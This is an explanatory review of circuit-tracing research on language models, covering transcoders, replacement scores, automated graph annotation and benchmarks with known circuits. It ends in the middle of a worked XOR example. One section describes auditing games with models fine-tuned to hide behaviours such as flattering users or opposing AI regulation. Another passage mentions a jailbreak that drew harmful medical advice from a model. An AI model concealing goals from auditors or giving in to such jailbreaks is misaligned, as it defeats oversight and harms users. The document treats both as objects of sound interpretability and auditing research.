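*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) mapped circuits in Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, a year before Anthropic published circuit tracing. All the researchers except Can Rager, who was independent, worked at Northeastern University, MIT or the Technion. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which, unlike transcoders, don't imitate a layer's computation. For phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", they estimated how much each feature affected the model's choice between "do" and "does", then connected the features that mattered.

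Anything the SAEs failed to reproduce became an error term in the graph, much like Anthropic's later error nodes. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues note that this comparison favors the features, because a single error node can carry far more information than a neuron. Because the model was small, they could also estimate each feature's effect more accurately, using gradients at ten points instead of the single gradient used in the usual approximation.

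Three months later, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) presented transcoder circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Dunefsky was at Yale and Chlenski at Columbia. The paper lists no affiliation for Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind. Grants from AI Safety Support and the Long-Term Future Fund, along with a US National Science Foundation fellowship, paid for the work, and Yale supplied the computing power.

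"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" credits two earlier groups, one of them led by Adly Templeton of Anthropic, with proposing the transcoder, though neither had explored it in detail. The paper introduced a way to trace circuits with transcoders by multiplying a feature's activation by a weight. For two features at the same token position, that weight is the same on every prompt. With SAEs, the path between two features can run through an MLP whose response changes from prompt to prompt, so no fixed number describes the connection.

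Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their attribution graphs is essentially the same as that of the transcoder paper, extended to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Anthropic published its results on Haiku nine months after the transcoder paper appeared.

A method developed mainly outside the companies has reached a production model. It is less clear that companies would notice work by strangers, because in this case the two sides were already talking to each other. Dunefsky and colleagues thank Joshua Batson, a senior author of Anthropic's study, for a discussion that inspired them to investigate transcoders, and Marks and colleagues closely followed an Anthropic recipe to train their SAEs.

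### Comparing designs on GPT-2

Small models make it practical to compare transcoder designs, as Lindsey and colleagues did in the joint Neuronpedia review of August 2025. They trained several designs on GPT-2 Small, each for 100 million tokens, and calculated replacement scores on 260 selected prompts. They gave the per-layer transcoders 131,072 features per layer and the cross-layer transcoders only 32,768, so that both designs had roughly 2.3 or 2.4 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as GPT-2 Small.

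GPT-2 produces an unusually large vector at the first token of any text, which distorted the scores even in this simple setup. To correct for this, the researchers put an extra token at the start of every prompt and left it out of the graphs.

The CLTs generally scored higher than the PLTs, though not dramatically. Ameisen and colleagues had also found that CLTs scored higher on their 18-layer model, apparently by a larger margin. On one example prompt, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the PLT graph. The advantage may be smaller elsewhere. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that CLTs only matched or slightly outperformed PLTs when they replaced the MLPs in an image model.

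The review also concluded that researchers get the best graph of a given size by training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as they want to keep, then pruning.

One of the other designs was the skip transcoder, which comes from the non-profit EleutherAI. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear route from a transcoder's input h to its output:

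m̂ = W_dec · z + W_skip · h + b_dec

The extra matrix, W_skip, can model the linear part of the MLP's behavior, leaving the features z to learn the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, patching in a skip transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders' lower reconstruction error to make them better for circuits too, but had not tested this.

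Shabalin and Paulo then helped to run it for the Neuronpedia review. On GPT-2, per-layer transcoders with a skip connection reconstructed the MLPs more accurately than ordinary ones, but their replacement scores were generally worse, except when very few features were active. The researchers suspect that the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the skip connection carries, including those errors, counts toward reconstruction accuracy, but only what started in a feature counts toward the replacement score.

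### Choosing a metric

A second experiment in the review shows even more plainly how much depends on the score. It used the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability the original model gives token x, and q(x) is the probability from the replacement model without error nodes. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero if the two models give every token the same probability.

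The researchers took skip PLTs for GPT-2 and trained them further together to reduce both the KL divergence and the reconstruction error. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the share of the MLPs' output that the transcoders did not explain barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, and the researchers abandoned the approach. They acknowledge that a different balance between the two training goals might have worked.

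Judged by KL divergence, the same run would have counted as a 39% improvement. The fall in replacement score is small and comes from one set of transcoders, so it may not mean much by itself. The more secure result is that a large improvement in KL divergence did not improve the replacement score.

This can happen because the two scores measure different copies of the model. KL divergence measures only how closely the uncorrected copy's final predictions match the original model's. The replacement score is computed on the corrected copy and measures how much of the influence on the output runs through features. Transcoders trained together might learn to cancel one another's errors. If the layer 9 transcoder compensated for an error in layer 3, for example, the final predictions would improve, but neither transcoder would approximate its own MLP any better.

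The replacement score is useful only for comparing graphs with similar numbers of active units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out that a model's full set of MLP neurons gets a perfect score of 1.0 because it leaves no error, but a graph containing every neuron would be unreadable.

The same paper found a case where the best method depends on the metric. One method kept only the most active neurons in each layer and added a trained linear correction to their output. Across the models tested, it gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders but reconstructed the MLPs' output less accurately. On the replacement score, it did worse than Google's transcoders for Gemma but not worse than another type.

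None of these scores measures whether a feature is a stable fact about the model. The paper tested this by training transcoders twice on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. With a million features per transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run. That is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, and many of the matching features were near-copies of single neurons. Retraining a transcoder to see which features recur takes little compute for one layer of a small model, but it would take a great deal for a CLT the size of Haiku's.

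A sensible order for someone who wants to read graphs is to compare replacement scores at equal sparsity, check that the important features reappear in a second training run, and then intervene on the original model. KL divergence matters more to someone who wants to run the replacement model on its own.

### Does the ranking hold on a larger model?

The review repeated its main comparisons on Llama 3.2 1B, which is roughly ten times the size of GPT-2 Small. CLTs again performed best overall, but skip transcoders now outperformed ordinary PLTs. Skip transcoders still had worse replacement scores at a given reconstruction error, but their errors were now so much lower that they did better overall.

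A group that had tested only GPT-2 would have discarded a design that helps on Llama. Llama is bigger than GPT-2, but it also has a different kind of MLP, more layers and different training data. With only one model at each size, researchers can't tell which of these differences explain the result, let alone predict whether the design would help on a model a hundred times larger.

Comparisons of transcoders and SAEs are a reason for caution about extrapolating from small models. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the gap seemed to widen with size. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma Scope release reported transcoders to be strictly worse than SAEs trained on MLP outputs, across six layers of Gemma-2-2B. Model size may not explain the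 difference, because Dunefsky and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune the learning rate separately for SAEs and used the one that suited transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used different tuning on a purpose-built model with known features, and transcoders outperformed SAEs in every configuration.

A ranking of methods on small models is more likely to hold on larger ones if the reason for it doesn't depend on model size. The case for CLTs meets this condition, because they collapse steps that repeat from layer to layer, and larger models usually have more layers. But the original model may really perform those repeated steps. On the Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues saw "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other in the PLT graph, but this exchange didn't appear in the CLT graph. If the exchange is real, the CLT graph is simpler because it omits part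 of the mechanism.

A proper test would train both designs on several sizes from one model family, with the same data, separate tuning at each size and at least two random starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that design A beats design B by 0.08 in replacement score on a model with 1 billion parameters, by 0.06 at 4 billion and by 0.04 at 12 billion. The gap shrinks by about 0.037 for every tenfold increase in size, and a straight line fitted on that scale reaches zero at around 150 billion parameters. A company with a larger model should not adopt A on this evidence. Extending the same line gives a gap of about 0.03 at 27 billion, which researchers could check with one more pair of training runs before advising anyone. If two runs of the same design typically differ by 0.02, the size at which the gap reaches zero is very uncertain, and researchers should say only that the advantage appears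 to shrink.

Comparisons between model sizes also need to account for the number of features. Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 have about 262,000 features per layer at every size. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that, two-thirds of the way through the model, near-copies of single neurons made up 5.9% of the features in the 1-billion-parameter version and 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter version. The paper attributes the general trend to the fixed number of features, since bigger models have more neurons to copy. But neurons per layer only triple between those two versions, while the share of copies rises sixfold, so other factors may contribute. A test that let the number of features grow with the model would help show how much of the trend comes from keeping that number fixed.

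### Reading graphs automatically

Even with better transcoders, someone still has to read the graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu of Stanford estimate that fully annotating a graph takes one to two hours. Most of the work is sorting features into supernodes, which are groups of features that share a role, such as "Texas" or "say Austin". In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), they used GPT-5 mini, a commercial language model, for this work.

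The model first writes a description of each feature from the output tokens it promotes or suppresses and five passages that activate it. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges duplicates and drops irrelevant groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline's feature groups with those in 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated for the *circuit-tracer* library. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups, when the pipeline used the top 50 features, and 67% of the time for the human groups. In another test, it had to recognize passages that activate the group, and it scored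 82% for both kinds of group.

The first test favors the pipeline because GPT-5 mini had sorted the features by their descriptions. A person who grouped two features because of their positions in the graph would lose points. The pipeline ignores those positions and the edges between features, which is odd for a method that interprets graphs.

It did better on a more demanding test of 100 questions like the Dallas one, finding a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. Switching that group off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues used only one model, one set of transcoders and one annotator.

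Cheap labels also allow searches that would take too long by hand. The team annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a second language model rate them, and read the ten most promising, of which two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active while Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. Gemma went on to write about the Flathead River. The thousand annotations would cost about $50 at 5 cents each, and would take at least a thousand hours by hand. At that price, the search is a useful way to find hypotheses even if it yields only two interesting graphs in a thousand.

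*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) judges a feature by how it responds to a few new prompts written to test it. For the Dallas question, one feature was most active on "is". On the new prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the method labels it "say capital" rather than treating it as a detector of "is". Fixed rules turn these patterns into labels, so a researcher can see why a feature got its name and change the rule.

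They tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another, for example by turning down a model's Indiana features and turning up its Minnesota ones. The table shows how often the new answer appeared in the model's continuation. One control used random features from the same layers, and the other used the features with the most influence in the graph. All three methods could search for the best intervention strength.

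| Questions about | Labeled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The controls are the most reusable part of this work. Random features almost never produced the right new answer, but in three of the four domains they suppressed the original answer more than the labeled groups did. An experiment that only shows the original answer disappearing is therefore poor evidence for a label.

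Only the Dallas graph had human labels to compare with. When the target was Austin, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and the human ones for 38. But the human annotation used only 21 features, compared with the pipeline's 458, and worked almost as well. The method is also untested beyond two-step factual questions in English on Gemma-2-2B, and the authors adjusted its rules by hand on pilot graphs. They think some of the failures may occur because the graphs hold attention fixed while the swaps let it change.

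A computer can also analyze a graph without anyone labeling its features. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2026) reduced the graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning to statistics, such as the number of features left after pruning and how densely they were connected. A classifier trained on these statistics learned to tell wrong steps from right ones.

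Given one wrong and one right arithmetic step, the classifier ranked them correctly 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative. On school math problems, the figures were 70% and 63%, and to catch 95% of the errors the classifier would also have to flag 80% of the correct steps. The signs of error also differed from task to task. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computation to be a practical checker, and present it as a scientific instrument.

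### Combining graphs from several prompts

An attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds in general. Lindsey and colleagues listed merging graphs as an open problem in August 2025, and researchers working with small models have since proposed partial solutions.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) asks about the same fact in several phrasings. Token positions change with the wording, so it adds up a feature's scores over all positions in a prompt and rescales the total to make prompts comparable. It drops features whose effect changes direction from one phrasing to another. For the rest, it combines the scores Φ from m phrasings with a power mean:

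M = ((Φ₁^ρ + … + Φₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ determines which features count as important. Suppose one feature scores 4 on each of two phrasings, and another scores 0 on one and 8 on the other. With ρ = ½, the steady feature gets 4 and the erratic one gets 2. With ρ = 2, the steady feature still gets 4, but the erratic one gets about 5.7. A researcher looking for the general mechanism would use ρ = ½, and one looking for anything that matters in some wording would use ρ = 2.

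*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines prompts that ask about different facts. It records which input words activated each feature on each prompt and which outputs the feature promoted. It then groups features with similar records across the prompts where they appear together, and language models write and score a description of each group. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method recovered the two-step circuit for state capitals. It also found groups behind a jailbreak that got the model to give harmful medical advice, and changing the groups' activity changed that behavior.

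The team, from Stanford and the non-profit Transluce, used the model's own neurons as features, so they did not need to train transcoders. They repeated the analysis on Qwen3 32B, a model four times as large.

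## Testing tracing methods where the right answer is known

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for the original model's MLPs. The transcoders are trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, but they aren't required to compute them in the same way. Barez and colleagues list this problem, called proxy fidelity, among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability. Nobody can say how serious it is in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism. Researchers therefore test their methods on models whose mechanism they know from another source.

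### Same outputs, different computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so the list alone isn't enough to identify which one was used.

Olah, who works at Anthropic, built a small example. A layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

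|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these two pieces. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single input, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. This time the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognized this input and produced the whole answer. The layer itself has no special rule for this input, but the transcoder is trained to use few features at a time, and one memorized feature can replace three general ones.

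Ordinary training text contains many repeated passages, so the same thing could happen in real transcoders. Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. In the true layer, each output responds only to its own input, while the memorized feature makes each of the three outputs respond to all three inputs. Penalizing this difference removed the memorized feature but left some other features slightly distorted. He presents this as preliminary, and he doesn't think a transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian perfectly, because superposition blurs it.

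Olah's example shows that a transcoder can reproduce a layer well while having the wrong parts, but some papers still treat matching outputs as proof of a sound decomposition. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that a replacement model agreed with a 0.6-billion-parameter original on 98.7% of tokens. It concluded that poor decomposition could not explain why certain circuits were missing at that size, which doesn't follow from the agreement.

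Tracing the model's own neurons avoids the stand-in. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. A neuron graph can't contain a memorized feature that the model lacks, but it can still omit something important, and the person labeling it can still misread it.

### Faithful, complete or only plausible

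A graph is faithful if the steps it shows are steps the model takes. It is complete if it includes every step that matters to the output, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. Suppose Gemma uses both the route through Texas and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A graph with only the Texas route would be faithful and plausible, but incomplete. A graph in which a memorized feature replaced the Texas step would be unfaithful, even if it predicted "Austin" perfectly.

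Plausibility is the weakest evidence of the three, because people label features with an idea of the answer already in mind.

Much of the literature uses "faithfulness" more narrowly, to mean that the model still gives the same output after researchers ablate (overwrite the activity of) everything outside the circuit. A circuit can pass this test without being the one the model normally uses, so researchers also need to check ablation scores against known mechanisms.

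### Models built to order

The most direct way to know a model's mechanism is to write it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The paper compares interpretability research without such models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. One of its programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". In the compiled model, one step marks each "x" and a later attention step averages the marks, so a tracing method should find those two steps in that order.

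Compiled models are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two concepts share dimensions. A method could do well on them because they lack superposition, which is the problem transcoders are meant to handle.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the test more realistic in *InterpBench* by training ordinary transformers to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the transformer, such as an attention head. During training, they ran the transformer on one input but replaced a component's output with its output from a second input, then made the same swap in the matching step of the program. The training penalized the transformer if its answer differed from the program's.

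This alone is not enough, because if the program computes 3x + 2, unassigned components may do part of the computation even when the assigned ones respond correctly to every swap. So Gupta and colleagues also swap the unassigned components and penalize any change in the answer. They trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on all the validation data, which usually took one to eight hours on a single workstation GPU.

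The collection has 86 models. Of these, 85 implement Tracr-style programs, and the other performs a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary".

InterpBench, where the correct circuits are known, helped settle a comparison between two tracing methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them, while subnetwork probing learns which components to keep. The two had scored about the same in earlier tests, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

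Part of its lead over methods that use gradients may come from the way the models were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they performed perfectly. This matters for circuit tracing, which computes its edges with gradients. The known circuits may also not be exactly right, since setting components outside them to zero did affect the output, though Gupta and colleagues point out that many in the field consider that kind of ablation unreliable.

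InterpBench can't yet test transcoders properly. Its circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, not features, and each model performs only one task, so it has few features to separate. Gupta and colleagues left out SAEs for this reason. They suggest giving each model several circuits and assigning steps to smaller parts of a layer.

### Mechanisms worked out after training

A second source of known answers is trained networks that researchers have already reverse-engineered. The clearest cases are tiny transformers trained only on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Researchers have almost completely described the algorithm that some of these transformers learned, so they can test whether a transcoder recovers a mechanism that training produced, though only in a network that performs a single task.

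For language models such as GPT-2, the circuits that researchers worked out by hand are less certain. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the behavior. When a new method's result differs from a published circuit, the new result may be the correct one.

Weight-sparse models are a compromise between networks built with circuits chosen in advance and ordinary trained networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The models learn their own circuits, but each neuron has so few connections that a person can follow them. For 20 simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller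 than in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Keeping only the small circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and deleting them from the full model severely reduced it.

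In another circuit, the model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so the team predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes in both the circuit and the complete model, as well as in ordinary models of similar ability. I find this more convincing than the ablation result because the researchers used the mechanism to predict an error they had not yet seen.

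Even in weight-sparse models, the right answer is open to dispute. The LessWrong post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results of OpenAI's team and then presented evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. Checking a method against single weights is a safer use of these models, because *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain many of those weights one by one.

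*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes some of the doubt with a solver, a program that either proves a claim or finds a counterexample. In a model the size of GPT-2, it verified a three-edge circuit for closing quotation marks on all 1,280 prompts in a declared set. To do this, the researchers removed the model's normalization steps and replaced some attention heads with programs, so the result applies to the altered model.

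### Models with a planted goal

Researchers can also fine-tune a model to have a secret and then ask investigators to find it. In these auditing games, a tool counts as useful if investigators who have it do better than those who don't. In the Neuronpedia review, Lindsey and colleagues proposed a benchmark of such models, with secrets ranging from a single hidden word to a complex goal.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or flattering the user, that the models don't reveal when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read the answers. The training method also mattered a lot, with behaviors taught through synthetic documents being easier to find than those taught through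 demonstrations.

These games test whether a tracing method is useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for, which no compiled program can test. But they provide little evidence about whether a graph's edges are right, because fine-tuning determines what the model does but not how it does it. A graph could lead an investigator to the secret even if the mechanism it shows is wrong.

Researchers also need to check that a model actually shows the behavior planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. Each model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and had to exceed the unmodified Qwen3-14B's rate by at least 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the uncertainty range. Only seven passed, so an investigator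 who found nothing in one of the other six might have been correct. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a tool that finds planted behaviors also finds ones that arise naturally.

### Scoring a recovered circuit

When every edge of the true circuit is known, scoring a tracing method looks simple. Suppose the circuit has 20 edges and the method returns 25, of which 15 are correct.

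Precision = 15 / 25 = 60%

Recall = 15 / 20 = 75%

Precision falls when the method adds false edges, and recall falls when it misses true ones, so recall roughly measures completeness. If the model has 400 possible edges, 25 chosen at random would include only one or two true ones, so the method did better than chance.

But these scores count every edge equally. The five missing edges might be minor, or they might include every connection into the output, which would leave a graph with 75% recall and no complete path from the prompt to the answer. An edge also counts as correct even if its sign is wrong, as when the graph shows a feature promoting an answer it actually suppresses. The scores also depend on the researcher's cutoff for including an edge.

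If the true circuit is A → B → C and a tracing method skips a step, returning A → B and A → C, its precision and recall are both 50%. But A does affect C through B, so an intervention on A would seem to confirm the false edge A → C.

Attribution graphs pose a harder problem, because researchers must decide which transcoder features match which variables in the true circuit before they can count anything. For example, the circuit may have one variable for "the letter is x" where the transcoder has six features that each cover part of it. A loose matching rule can make almost any graph look good.

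### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt at a common standard. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions. It uses Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, plus an InterpBench-style model with a known IOI circuit. Developers submit their results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on hidden test data.

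One track of the benchmark asks methods to find the circuit for a task. For a circuit C in a model N, it computes:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the answer that would be correct for an altered prompt. The symbol ∅ stands for the model with every component ablated. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 in the ablated one and 3 in the circuit, f is 0.75. The benchmark computes f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is a perfect score.

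On the model with the known circuit, the benchmark instead reports AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Random ranking scores about 0.5.

| Method | AUROC, known IOI circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI (lower is better) | CMD, Llama on hard science questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
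| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Exact patching measures each edge's effect by replacing its signal. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effect from gradients, and the two integrated gradients (IG) versions average gradients over several points. Information flow routes use only the similarity between vectors, without interventions.

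Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs performs best overall. Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2, but it does worse than chance at recovering the true edges of the known circuit, perhaps because the team could run it on only a few examples. Information flow routes recover those edges as well as EAP-IG-inputs does, although their CMD on GPT-2 is 14 times worse. These results suggest that a good CMD doesn't guarantee the right edges. They don't prove that the two kinds of score conflict, because the scores come from different models and there is only one known circuit.

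The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the answer it is about to give. Researchers swap the features the method identifies between two prompts and check whether the output changes as it should. On easy science questions in Gemma-2 2B, it did so 88% of the time, averaged over layers, for directions trained with knowledge of the variable, compared with 82% for a selection of the model's plain dimensions and 70% for a selection of SAE features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition built on the benchmark improved circuit finding by combining several methods and dropping components whose effects were unstable.

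None of the circuit methods in the original comparison builds transcoder graphs, and there seems to be no established benchmark that scores attribution graphs against known circuits. Building one would be a good project for a university group. The group would need models with several planted circuits each, and transcoders trained on those models. Before seeing any graphs, it would also need to set a rule for matching features to variables.

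Such a benchmark should not rely on ablation scores alone. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual score correctly ranks pairs of equal-sized circuits by how well they reproduce the model's answers on new prompts. For circuits found by four automatic methods in pretrained models, the worse circuit ranked higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They attribute these errors to the unnatural inputs a circuit receives when it is cut off from the rest of the model. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases.

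The score's accuracy depended heavily on the type of ablation. On a task about comparing years, it misranked 4.4% of the constructed pairs when signals from outside the circuit were replaced with values from other prompts, and 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros. But the test of behavior also runs the circuit with replaced signals, so it doesn't check the mechanism independently. Some misrankings may also arise because one score compares whole probability distributions and the other compares only the chosen answer.

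### The "greater-than" test

The most direct check of circuit tracing on a trained language model also uses the year task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues examined the same circuit with transcoders in 2024.

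Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the test with a CLT. The team trained the CLT on 100 million tokens, with 49,152 features in each of GPT-2's 12 layers. About 79 features were active at a time, and the replacement model's top token matched the original's 59% of the time. The team traced the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. For each feature, they ran about 100 prompts with different starting years and charted which years the feature promoted.

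The graph's broad outline was correct. Most of the influence ran from the "11" to the final position, and the strongest features, mostly in later layers, promoted larger numbers.

The features differed in detail from the neurons found in 2023. The feature with the most influence on "18" promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favor 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. A third responded only to the year 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. One fairly influential feature even favored small numbers.

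Other features had no clear counterpart in the earlier work. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text it was most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons", so Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites.

Calling this a failure would be too harsh, because the team picked the features using a single prompt, and a search that starts from 1711 will naturally find features specialized for numbers near 11. The charts also show each feature's direct effect separately, and several crude features could together make a precise comparison. A fairer test would sum the effects of all the features for every starting year and check whether the boundary between promoted and suppressed years moves with the starting year.

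Lindsey and colleagues, however, think the narrowness probably comes from the way transcoder training rewards sparsity. If so, tracing more prompts would add entries to the apparent lookup table but wouldn't reveal a comparison. Goodfire concludes that the result validates CLTs as a way to find interesting structure, but also hints that they may represent a computation differently from the model. That possible difference deserves more weight, because someone who saw only the 1711 graph could easily conclude that GPT-2 compares years by looking them up.

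### Is addition a table or a rotation?

A similar disagreement arises over addition. Attribution graphs for sums contain "lookup-table" features that each respond to particular combinations of inputs. For 57 + 39, one such feature might respond when one number ends in 7 and the other in 9, and promote answers ending in 6.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found something else. In their 2025 paper on addition, they presented evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that goes around in circles while it climbs, and that the models add with trigonometry. The circular part can be pictured as a dial with ten positions, 36 degrees apart. The digit 7 sits at 252 degrees and 9 at 324. Adding the angles gives 576, which is one full turn plus 216, and 216 degrees is the position of 6. A network can add angles because of identities such as:

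cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

In the Neuronpedia review, Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like this one. Training a transcoder preserves information about the number but not the shape in which the model stores it. A transcoder can cover a circle with many separate features, each for a small arc, and still reproduce the layer's output well. The reader then sees what looks like a lookup table and has no reason to suspect that the model represents the number on a circle.

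Whether this makes the graph unfaithful depends on what the reader concludes from it. Olah distinguishes whether a transcoder has captured the true mechanism from whether it has described the mechanism simply. A graph whose features are accurate pieces of a circle is correct but clumsy, though a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the model memorized a table of sums.

Researchers could test the two accounts by rotating the model's internal representation of 7 by 36 degrees. If the model adds by rotation, the final digit of every sum should go up by one, including in combinations that are rare in the training text. If the model uses a table, the final digit might go up by one for only some combinations.

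Methods for combining graphs might recover more of the helix, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found it by studying many related sums together. They found the helix in trained models rather than building it in, so a graph that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

### Skipped steps

Planted circuits can decide such cases, as a one-week research sprint showed for CLTs. The team published its results on LessWrong as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, and the ICML 2026 conference lists a paper with the same title. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes:

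(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons that detect the differences:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, two of the four neurons equal 1 and i is 1. If only one pair differs, i is 0. So the network must first compute the differences, then use them to get the answer.

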